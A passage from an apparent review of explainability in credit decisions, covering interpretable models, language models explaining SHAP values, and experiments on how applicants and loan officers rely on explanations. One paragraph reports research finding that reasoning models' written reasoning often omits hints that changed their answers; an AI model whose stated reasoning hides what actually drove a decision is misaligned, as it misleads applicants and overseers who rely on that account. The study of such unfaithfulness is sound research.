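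Defenders of complex models argue that the gain is worth having. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites an estimate that machine learning could reduce the capital that banks must hold by 12.4% to 17%. For a bank holding £1 billion in capital against its loans, this would free £124 million to £170 million. But the paper also reports that logistic regression and similar models still dominate the estimation of default risk, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want the tightest limits on opaque models to apply to capital calculations.

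The other main reply is wider access to credit. FinRegLab (2023) saw this potential particularly where lenders combine machine learning with new data sources, but lenders could also use such data, including rent payments and bank account records, in an interpretable model. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) describes research that found credit scores were less precise for minority and low-income borrowers, and attributed this mainly to thin credit files, not to the type of model. Better data may therefore help these applicants more than a more complex model would.

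Rudin's claim therefore holds for some lenders and not others. Each lender can check by building the best interpretable model it can and comparing its accuracy with the complex model's on its own loans. If the difference is small, Rudin's argument is hard to rebut. If it is large, the lender has a reason to use the complex model for its accuracy, but the explanation still needs its own test. An interpretable model establishes the first premise of the argument for relying on explanations and helps with the second, but it doesn't help settle the third, which concerns telling good outputs from bad.

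### Language models as explainers

A language model must keep track of a list of SHAP values accurately before it can explain them to an applicant. Geng and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, and whether they could do without the list. They used GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

In the first experiment, the researchers gave the language models a ranked list of inputs and told them to reproduce it. The models made one error in 3,000 attempts, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months". Copying a list is a very easy task. The models did not write sentences or say whether an input had raised or lowered the risk, which a letter to an applicant might need to do.

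In the second experiment, the language models received the borrower's details and the predicted risk, but no ranking, and had to name the four most important inputs. For the boosted trees, the language models' answers matched 10–23% of the top four SHAP inputs. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would match about 17%. Giving the language models two worked examples raised the range to 20–38%.

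Newer language models would probably copy lists perfectly, but greater ability alone would not solve the second problem. A language model that is given only an application has no information about what a separate credit model computed, so it is likely to produce a sensible reason, based on what usually matters in lending, that may have had nothing to do with the decision. A language model that could run the credit model on altered applications might do much better, but it would then be carrying out an attribution or counterfactual method, which the lender would have to validate like any other.

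A language model can also introduce errors when it turns correct figures into prose. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP and LIME scores and gave the top four inputs, with the direction of each one's effect, to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model. In one case they audited, the text said that three of the four inputs had increased the applicant's risk when, according to the figures, they had reduced it. One case from a small, old model is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a program can catch such mistakes by comparing each statement in the letter with the figures behind it before the lender sends it.

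The researchers link the error partly to inputs whose effect changes direction. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. This can be reasonable, since a low income should count against an applicant and a high income in their favour. But a language model can't work out the direction from the input's name, and readers can't tell from its fluent prose that it has guessed.

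If a lender asked a language model to assess the application, the language model would be explaining its own decision instead of a separate credit model's, and there might be no SHAP values. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender might be tempted to treat this text as a record of how the model reached its decision.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old and the questions were not about lending, but an applicant's postcode could similarly change a loan decision from approval to refusal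 while the written reasoning covers only her income and debts. To find out, the lender would have to change the postcode and run the application again.

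## Experiments with consumers judging credit decisions

Most experiments on loan explanations ask participants how fair or trustworthy the lender's system seems. They don't test whether applicants understand an explanation or whether it helps them recognise a wrong decision, which would require including some wrong decisions. The largest experiment, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in February 2025, deliberately included errors and paid participants for correct answers.

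### The FCA experiment

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged the same five credit card applications. For each one, they imagined that the applicant's profile was their own, then read a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it, or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the lender had used an algorithm, which could make errors.

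The algorithm was a small decision tree, which the researchers built from credit files to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They counted two of its five decisions as correct and three as wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the applicants' details:

| Application | Income | Debt-collection accounts, past two years | Card limit in use | Decision | Planted error |
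|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40,000 | 0 | 11% | Approved | None |
| 2 | £21,117 | 4 | 96% | Refused | None |
| 3 | £40,000 | 0, but the lender's data showed 1 | 11% | Refused | Wrong data |
| 4 | £180,000 | 1 | 11% | Refused | Relied on one fact |
| 5 | £280,000 | 0 | 80% | Refused | Ignored income |

Anyone who compared the message with the profile could find the error in application 3. The other two errors were harder to see. In application 4, the tree refused someone solely because of one debt-collection account. In application 5, it refused someone for a late payment and heavy borrowing without taking their very high income into account. To challenge these refusals, participants had to decide that the algorithm's logic was unsound.

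The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation, all laid out as tables:

1. The data-centric explanation listed all six facts available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with the average for past applicants and the source of each fact.
2. The features-based explanation listed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
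3. The combination listed the facts used, with their importance and direction, and added the averages and sources.
4. The combination with a rule also gave the exact rule behind the decision. For application 4, the rule was to reject anyone with a debt-collection account in the past 24 months.

The data-centric explanation was the baseline, because it was the only one that did not describe how the algorithm treated the facts.

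### Better informed and less accurate

The first column of figures shows the result for the data-centric group, and the others show differences from that result in percentage points. Differences of one point or less were not statistically significant.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
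| 1: accepted correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2: accepted correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: challenged wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 4: challenged reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 5: challenged ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew the algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Knew the most important fact | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
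| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Participants who learned more about the algorithm's logic were worse at noticing when that logic was faulty. On average, the group that saw the rule failed to challenge about 39% of the three wrong refusals, compared with about 27% for the data-centric group. Both groups judged about 95% of the correct decisions correctly. Explanations also led to more accepted mistakes in the invented loan officer example, but here they brought no offsetting gain on correct decisions.

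The overall scores depend heavily on how many errors the researchers planted. If one decision in ten had been wrong, rather than three in five, and people had behaved the same way, the rule would have lowered overall accuracy by about one point instead of seven. A lender that tested its letters on a realistic mix of cases could easily miss the problem.

The explanations did teach participants something. Asked which change would be most likely to get a refused applicant accepted, 67% of the data-centric group correctly chose having fewer debt-collection accounts, compared with 83–85% in the other groups. Yet the other groups were less likely than the data-centric group to object in application 4, where the tree relied too heavily on the number of debt-collection accounts.

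Participants understood the algorithm's role poorly. Every message explained that the tool flagged risky applications for staff and did not decide alone, but no more than 46% of any group picked the matching description from a list, and only about a third of those who saw the rule did. Another question tested whether participants could tell if a fact counted for or against the applicant, but its results are hard to interpret because the research note describes a question about debt-collection accounts, while the annex shows one about income.

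Belton and colleagues contrast participants' higher confidence with their lower accuracy. The contrast is real, but the confidence question asked only how confident people would feel to "disagree with an algorithm-assisted decision if you thought it was wrong". Someone can feel ready to object to a bad decision and still fail to recognise one, so the confidence score is a poor guide to whether a lender's explanations work.

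The annex also reports whether people who challenged a wrong decision could identify the error. This matters because the lender's message promised to reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of each group that both challenged the decision and chose the right reason from the list:

| | Data-centric | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3: wrong data | 64% | 74–76% |
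| 5: ignored income | 31% | 14–16% |

Measured this way, explaining the algorithm's logic was clearly useful when the lender had the wrong data. It roughly halved the share of people who could have made a valid complaint about the ignored income. (For application 4, most people in every group who challenged the refusal chose the reason intended for application 5. The two reasons are so similar that this says little about what they understood.)

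### Two hypotheses, and a third

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they call speculative. One is that people may have found the mistake more easily when they had less to read. For application 3, the data-centric table had six rows, while the others had a single row showing the mistake, a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have.

The other hypothesis concerns "confirmatory information". When people learn how an algorithm reached its decision, they may check whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether that logic makes sense. In application 4, the rule rejected anyone with a debt-collection account, and the applicant had one, so the refusal looked right.

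The data-centric group may also have done better simply because its table drew attention to the applicant's income. Everyone could see income in the profile, but only the data-centric explanation repeated it, beside the average for past applicants. A participant judging application 4 saw £180,000 next to £43,166. The other explanations left income out because the tree had not used it.

That possibility can't account for the effect of the rule, because the combination explanations with and without it had identical tables and differed only in the rule. Adding the rule reduced challenges from 71% to 59% for application 4 and from 36% to 31% for application 5. This is the experiment's best evidence for the confirmatory hypothesis. It is also troubling for advocates of transparency, because the rule was the most complete and exact explanation anyone received.

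### How far the results reach

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, because the researchers thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge decisions they knew nothing about. The experiment can therefore show that some explanations work better than others, but not whether any of them works better than none. A refusal with no explanation might have made people more or less suspicious than the data-centric table did.

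The decision tree was also simple enough to read, so the researchers could describe its logic exactly. This makes the experiment a favourable test of the argument for relying on explanations, because the argument's first premise, that explanations are faithful to the model, held. A lender using SHAP or LIME on boosted trees could not assume this. But a complex model is less likely to refuse someone because of a single fact, so the errors in applications 4 and 5 may be cruder than those of a modern credit model.

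Some of the decisions treated as wrong are debatable. The error in application 3 was factual, but for applications 4 and 5 the researchers relied on their own predictions of who would miss a payment and designed the cases to resemble common machine-learning mistakes. A cautious lender might defend refusing someone who earned £180,000 but had a recent debt-collection account, so participants who accepted that refusal were not necessarily careless. Still, the explanation changed how many accepted it, even though the applicant's circumstances were the same.

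Each type of error also appeared in only one application, so the results may partly depend on the particular figures used. The applicants were hypothetical. A real applicant has more at stake than a small payment and knows far more about her finances than a six-line profile shows, but she may have to remember an old account instead of finding it on the same screen.

### Opinions about fairness and trust

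Other experiments have used refused loan applications to study what people think of automated decisions. These experiments can show whether an explanation makes a system seem fair, but a system can seem fair even when its decisions are wrong.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three studies in the UK: interviews with 19 people, an online experiment with 325 and another with 65. Participants read about fictional people whom a computer had refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, among other things. They rated statements such as whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

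- how strongly each input had counted for or against the person
- how much an input would have to change to alter the decision, which amounts to a counterfactual
- the most similar case in the model's past data
- statistics on how people of the same age, sex or occupation had fared

In the larger online experiment, each participant saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation, and the style made little difference to most ratings. In the smaller one, participants saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. Here the style mattered, and participants rated the similar-case explanation as less fair than the counterfactual one. Getting one letter from one lender is more like the larger experiment, so the choice of style will probably do little for a lender's reputation.

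Binns and colleagues also found that people who felt they understood the process were more likely to think the outcome was deserved, an unexpected correlation of 0.36. This is a reason for caution about explanations that leave people feeling they understand, though it doesn't show that understanding causes acceptance. Some interviewees judged the computer by whether its reasoning resembled their own, which is a test of persuasiveness. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a model, and said that faithfulness was not their concern. They measured only people's opinions.

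Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, took their explanations from a real model, a random forest that was right about 80% of the time on home loan applications. They randomly assigned 397 people to four levels of information about applicants whom the model had refused. Each level added to the one before, and participants rated the system on scales from 1 to 5:

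| Information about the refusal | Felt adequately informed | Found the system trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The factors the model used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Plus a ranking of their importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

Trust rose by half a point from the lowest level of explanation to the highest, although no single addition raised it by a statistically significant amount. In the group given no explanation, 79% felt they lacked the information to judge whether the process was fair, while only 22% of the group given the most explanation asked for more.

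The extra information seems to have raised trust by making people feel informed. Once the researchers controlled for that feeling, more information slightly reduced trust. They suspect that some participants disliked learning certain things, such as that the model considered gender. Others were reassured to see gender at the bottom of the ranking. This reassurance may be misplaced, since the ranking described the model's behaviour across all applicants, and an input with little influence overall can still decide an individual case.

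One participant thought it odd that the loan's length ranked low in importance when changing it would have secured approval. The two explanations were consistent, because the ranking applied to the whole model and the counterfactual to one applicant. But few people without training would know this, so a lender that sends both may give applicants two true statements that seem to conflict.

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), an earlier experiment with a similar loan system, measured trust by having people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the automated decision system". Participants who have seen a refusal and its explanation, but no record of who repaid, have little basis for answering beyond their impression of the explanation.

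Schoeffer and colleagues recognise this limit. They measured only opinions, and everyone judged the same model. They propose comparing a trustworthy system with an untrustworthy one. If the explanations work, people should feel better informed about the untrustworthy one and trust it less. If trust rises for both systems, the explanations are encouraging over-reliance.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) measured participants' trust in AI during a loan approval game. They played with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other, trained on partly scrambled data, about 65% accurate. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a list of important inputs, 3.87 with more context, and 4.22 when participants could question the system.

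Only 15 people took part, or about four for each type of explanation. Sunny reports that this was enough to detect medium-sized effects, but a comparison of four groups would normally need well over 100 people. The game recorded every decision, but the paper reports only ratings, and its table of trust scores does not separate the good model from the bad one. According to Sunny, people were more accepting of the bad model when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. This suggests over-reliance, but the sample is too small to establish it.

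In a related study, *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) interviewed seven people and let them resubmit loan applications with different details. One participant was approved with an income of 30,000 but refused with 25,000, and separately complained that an explanation did not match what the system had done. An applicant can make that complaint only if she can rerun the model, as Huang and Grote proposed.

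### Following financial advice

Experiments on financial advice come closer to measuring reliance, because participants choose whether to follow the advice and their choices affect how much they earn. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021), participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks. Each day they saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number after they had chosen their own, and they could switch to it.

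Every group received advice of the same quality, but the wording differed. Some participants read that the advice came from a human expert and some that it came from an algorithm, with no further detail. Others also read that the algorithm used years of data from lemonade stands, that it also used their own past sales and market demand, or that it was 90% certain.

The message about certainty led more people to take the advice at first. The wording mattered less while the advice was perfect. On day 7, the researchers had the algorithm recommend ten cups when nobody wanted any. Many people stopped following its advice, but the drop was much smaller among those who had read about the inputs or the certainty. Participants who received an explanation were also willing to pay more for the advice.

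The explanations changed people's behaviour with real money at stake, but they did not describe how the advice was actually produced. The researchers had set the advice to equal the coming demand on every day except day 7, so no algorithm had worked it out from sales data. A sentence about the advice's supposed source was enough to keep people following it after a serious mistake.

In this game, they were right to keep following the advice, because it was perfect again from the next day. If the adviser had really broken down, following it would have cost them money. The explanations also could not have helped anyone avoid the failure on day 7, because the forecast was sunny and ten cups was a sensible number to make. The experiment therefore measured how explanations affect reliance, but it could not test whether they make reliance more appropriate.

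More recent work still treats adoption as a central outcome. Ioannou, Tavalaei and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explainability In AI-Driven Financial Decision Making*, study how the quality of an explanation, the type of adviser and the level of risk affect whether people take up financial recommendations. They start from the observation that many users can't judge AI advice for themselves and so rely on the explanation. If so, a provider can increase adoption by improving its explanations without improving its advice.

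### Understanding a decision and spotting a mistake

The second and third premises are that people understand explanations and can then tell good decisions from bad. None of these experiments had all four features needed to test both premises: a group without explanations, a test of understanding that does not rely on self-assessment, some decisions known to be wrong, and a record of what people did about those decisions.

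| | Group without an explanation | Tested understanding | Included known errors | Reported people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | In two of three studies | No | No | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sunny | Yes | No | Yes, through a weak model | No |
| Ben David and colleagues | Yes | No | One, which nobody could foresee | Yes |
| Belton and colleagues | No | Yes | Three | Yes |

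The FCA experiment supports a limited version of the premise about understanding. Most people can learn from a short table which fact mattered most to a decision, but many of them will still misunderstand what the algorithm does. In the other loan studies, participants reported whether they felt they understood or had enough information. Such answers are poor evidence of understanding, because the group that saw the rule in the FCA experiment was the most satisfied with the information it received and the least accurate.

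In these experiments, whether an explanation helps an applicant tell good decisions from bad depends on what she already knows. She knows whether she ever had a debt-collection account, so she can check an explanation that names one. Freiesleben and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by argument, counting wrong data as one of three kinds of evidence against an individual decision. But an applicant has no records of how other borrowers with one such account and a high income behaved, so she has little to compare a lender's stated rule with and may well accept it.

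A lender could therefore reasonably expect its explanations to help customers correct their files, but it should not treat a lack of complaints as a sign that its model is sound. It would also have to find out whether customers act on what they notice. Participants in the FCA experiment challenged a refusal by clicking a button, whereas a real applicant has to write to the lender, wait for an answer and perhaps find documents. Trials with real customers, such as one at a savings bank, can measure this better. People who know how borrowers behave, such as loan officers, should be the ones to question the rule itself.

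## Experiments with people acting as lenders

In most experiments on lending with AI advice, members of the public act as loan officers. They read a few facts about an applicant, see what an AI recommends and decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers choose cases whose right answer they already know, so they can count how often people follow bad advice. A bank usually can't do this for applicants it refuses. However, the participants know little about lending and have little to lose.

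### Choosing not to look

An explanation can't improve a decision if the lender never reads it. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people acting as lenders want explanations. According to the description of the set-up in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), Chan recruited 2,512 people online and asked them to review pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed borrowers who needed the money for living expenses. Participants saw details such as income, race, gender and family size. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

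The loans in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025) were real and issued by a private US lender. Under the plan, if a participant's response was drawn at random, that person's answers alone would determine what the lender approved. Chan planned to exclude anyone who failed a question testing whether they understood this.

According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 only if the borrower repaid. Many could also choose whether to see the AI's prediction, its explanation, or both. Chan planned several versions of this choice, including one with a hint that the AI might have used financial facts and another with a hint that it might have used demographic ones.

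*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap was about 10 points when the wording drew attention to checking the AI for unfairness.

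These participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. The gap shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. It almost disappeared when an arbitrary detail (the plan was to use odd or even phone numbers) replaced race and gender.

According to Chan, people skipped the explanation because they preferred not to know. Participants whose bonus depends on repayment can expect to earn more by refusing the borrower with a 90% risk. If they learn that the AI marked this borrower down for being a woman or not being White, they have to give up some of their expected bonus or knowingly go along with discrimination. If they skip the explanation, they can refuse the borrower without facing that choice. However, the bonus accounts for only part of the avoidance. More than half of the participants who could skip the explanation did, so many with a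 fixed bonus must have skipped it too.

Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally when an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three-quarters of participants still followed the AI. Participants' own estimates of the borrowers' future performance did not explain the change. Those who overrode the AI seem to have done so because they objected to how it had reached its prediction, even if they thought the prediction was right.

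This is a real benefit of explanations, but it differs from the one claimed in the four-premise argument, because a lender who rejects a discriminatory recommendation has not necessarily caught a mistake about repayment. The discrimination in the experiment was also unusually obvious. American lenders may not use race or sex to decide who gets credit, so a loan officer would rarely see either on a SHAP chart. She is more likely to see a postcode or a gap in employment, and may not recognise it as a stand-in for something the law forbids.

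Choosing not to know did not protect lenders from blame. In another part of the study, participants could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of lenders who were paid based on repayment and had accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51% higher for lenders who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender influenced the recommendations. A bank that makes explanations optional should therefore check whether its staff open them, especially if it also pays them based on loan performance.

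### When an explanation is worth more

The second experiment in Chan's *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) removed the moral conflict and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Chan planned for 1,000 participants, who had to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. A random draw then set the price, and anyone whose bid was high enough bought the explanation at that price. This method gives people no reason to bid more or less than they think the explanation is worth.

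After their first bid, participants received a free private note revealing that the applicant's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training course. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant job loss.

The note should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed both to judge whether the label was right. If the explanation included the employment gap, the participant would know that the AI had probably misjudged this applicant. If it included only other factors, such as heavy debt, the training course would be no reason to doubt the label. The argument for relying on explanations depends on cases like this, in which a person knows something that the model does not and can use the explanation to judge whether it matters.

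Participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough about the applicant. When Chan first walked people through the two possibilities, their bids rose by 23.7% after reading the note. Everyone bid without the note first, so part of the fall could have come from being asked twice. But the people who received the lesson also bid twice in that order, and their bids rose.

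This experiment is some of the better evidence for explanations. Chan found that explanations made decisions more accurate when people could combine them with private information. The experiment also suggests that a short lesson can teach people when an explanation is useful, at least when there is one unusual fact and one possible reason. A loan officer looking at a chart of 30 inputs would find it harder to work out which ones her own information affects.

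### Dashboards and chatbots

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether looking at explanations makes people better at rejecting bad AI advice, using 306 participants and ten loan applications. For each application, participants read eleven facts and decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications.

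The researchers divided participants into five groups of about 61:

- **Advice only:** the recommendation with no explanation.
- **Dashboard:** five tools, including SHAP, a counterfactual and a what-if tool for changing the application and running it again.
- **Button chat:** the same five tools in a chat window, where people chose questions from a menu.
- **Steered chat:** a button chat that also directed people to the three facts they had relied on in their first decision.
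- **Language-model chat:** a chat in which people could type any question and GPT-4, now an old model, chose a tool and described the result.

The last two rows of the table show scores from 0 to 1, averaged across participants. One covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the other covers the reverse.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | Language-model chat |
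|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Kept their own right answer | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more and made them significantly worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong. The language-model chat had the worst effect, reducing the score for keeping right answers from 0.57 to 0.11. The gains in correcting their own mistakes were smaller and less certain. Only the button chat clearly helped, and even that result missed the researchers' strictest threshold. The two effects largely cancelled out, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. No group did as well as the AI would have done alone.

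People had stopped providing much of a check on the AI, which the accuracy figures alone would not show. The what-if tool did not prevent this. Freiesleben and colleagues, and Huang and Grote, had recommended something similar, but for rejected applicants, who may know that a fact in their file is wrong. The participants here had only the facts that the AI had, and no reason to think that any were false.

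More effort did not help either. On average, people with the language-model chat took 62 minutes and those who saw only the advice took 22, but the chat users had a weaker grasp of which facts mattered most to the AI than people with the other explanation tools. A newer language model might describe the tools' results more accurately, but it would probably also be more convincing.

According to He and colleagues, participants may have had an "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning they thought they understood something better than they did. In a further analysis, participants who reported better understanding and more trust also tended to rely too much on the AI, though some people may simply be inclined to believe both the AI and its explanations.

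### Counterfactuals and confident mistakes

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an experiment with 288 people that used the same public loan records. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence, and its 83% accuracy in testing. Each of the other four groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation: similar past applications, a SHAP chart, a rule produced by Anchors, or three counterfactuals. After eight practice loans with feedback, everyone decided on eight more without feedback and earned £0.12 for each right answer.

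The AI was wrong on three of those eight loans. The researchers chose more errors than its test accuracy would suggest because they wanted to see whether people would over-rely on it. These figures average their loan-by-loan results:

| AI's stated confidence | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 88% (two loans) | 79% (two loans) |
| Low | 57% (three loans) | 72% (one loan) |
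| All eight loans | 69% | 77% |

Participants followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. They made the right decision on about 52% of the loans, but would have reached 62.5% by following the AI every time. The choice of the eight loans explains part of this. High confidence roughly tripled the odds that someone would follow the AI, but two of the three wrong recommendations came with high confidence and three of the five right ones came with low confidence.

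Not all of that 77% is reliance, because these participants, unlike those in the TU Delft experiment, did not first decide alone. Another weakness of both experiments is that they count a decision as right when it matches the dataset's "accept" or "reject" label for that application, which is not the same as correctly predicting who will repay.

In the main test, no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Counterfactuals and SHAP charts came closest, but direct comparisons between the groups also showed no reliable differences. In an exploratory analysis that separated right from wrong advice, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals increased people's reliance on the AI when it was right.

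Judging that result requires knowing how people responded when the AI was wrong. If counterfactuals had made people ten percentage points more likely to follow every recommendation, good or bad, accuracy on these eight loans would have risen by 2.5 points without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes.

There is some evidence that counterfactuals did more than this. The reliance result comes from a statistical model that compares how counterfactuals affected people's use of right and wrong advice. A positive figure could mean that people followed right advice more, followed wrong advice less, or both. The corresponding model for accuracy mostly supports the idea that they followed wrong advice less. On the usual reading of its figures, people with counterfactuals made better decisions when the AI was wrong and about equally good ones when it was right. Cau and Spano describe a trade-off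 in which counterfactuals improve decisions overall but may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

Counterfactuals may have reduced over-reliance, possibly by showing that a recommendation was borderline because a small change would have reversed the AI's decision. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only three wrong recommendations. The loan-by-loan figures also combine all the types of explanation, so the size of any reduction from counterfactuals is unclear.

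Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP charts. A bank that asked its staff which explanation was clearest might therefore reject the only type that showed signs of helping people catch mistakes.

Two earlier experiments that Cau and Spano describe give more reason for caution about other types of explanation, though neither involved lending. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict incomes and found signs that feature-based explanations increased over-reliance when the AI was wrong. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) gave people a stock-trading task and found that they over-relied on a confident but mistaken AI more when they saw similar past cases than when they saw feature-based or rule-based explanations.

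Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some predicted whether borrowers would repay, while others predicted whether people awaiting trial would be arrested again or miss their court date. The researchers tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's risk estimate and incorporating it into the decision.

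Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than without the algorithm. But in all conditions of both tasks, people could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. They also responded to its estimates in racially biased ways. The gain in accuracy came from having a useful algorithm and did not require people to know when to overrule it.

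### Effects on people's own beliefs

In one experiment, explanations made people follow the AI less. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) used an investment game that is a much simplified version of lending. A participant starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or invest them with a borrower. If she invests and the borrower repays, both end up with 20. If he doesn't repay, she has nothing and he has 30. The borrowers were real people whose choices the researchers had recorded in an earlier study.

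Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including gender, patience and competitiveness. For 20 of their decisions they also saw an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, which was right about 70% of the time. Of the participants, 306 saw only the prediction, while 301 also saw a LIME chart. Participants received no feedback on how their investments turned out.

People who saw only the prediction overrode it 22.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% for people who also saw the chart. One sentence in the working paper reverses this result, but the figures are clear. The two groups had almost the same opinion of the AI's accuracy, so reliance fell without a measurable fall in trust. Bauer and colleagues conclude that explanations shifted attention from the prediction to the facts about the borrower.

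They see this as a promising way to stop people from accepting predictions automatically. It may be, but the override rate alone can't show whether the predictions people rejected were wrong. The additional overrides could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to 5.2 percentage points. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, overriding it more often at random would make decisions worse.

The explanations still affected participants' judgments after the AI's help was removed. Participants had judged ten borrowers before seeing any predictions, and they judged the same ten again at the end without help. Those who had seen the charts now gave more weight to competitiveness, patience and gender, the three facts that LIME had marked as most important. But they did not give less weight to agreeableness, which they had considered important from the start, although LIME had not marked it as important.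 Participants adopted the parts of the explanation that supported their existing views and kept their strongest belief when the explanation contradicted it.

This learning happened mainly among participants who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time. They had seen only what the model used and never found out who repaid, so they had not learned from results.

An inexperienced loan officer could learn from a good model which facts matter. But an officer who comes to weigh facts as the model does will also tend to share its mistakes, and so be less likely to notice them. If the charts show gender or something closely related to it, they may strengthen a prejudice that the officer then applies to applicants the model never scored. The experiment lasted under half an hour, so nobody knows how large these effects would be after years of daily use.

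Explanations can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some experts first received explanations of how the AI made its predictions. Their confidence then matched their performance more closely, and they handed over more predictions and made better choices about which ones to hand over.

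These benefits appeared only when the explanations showed that the AI's reasoning differed from the expert's. The disagreement made people less sure of themselves, which helped those who had been overconfident but could also lower people's confidence when they were doing well. In lending, a good officer might then give up sound judgements too easily, as many participants did in the TU Delft experiment. An officer whose reasoning already matched the AI's would gain nothing, even if both were wrong.

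### What makes a mistake easy to catch

Studies outside lending help to show why explanations produce such different results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In its maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the answer easier to check. Larger rewards for being right also encouraged checking.

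A SHAP chart doesn't show whether a prediction is right, even when it accurately reflects how the model made it. This makes the prediction harder to check than a route through a maze, where anyone can see whether the route crosses a wall. If checking is hard and the explanation sounds reasonable, accepting the recommendation is easier.

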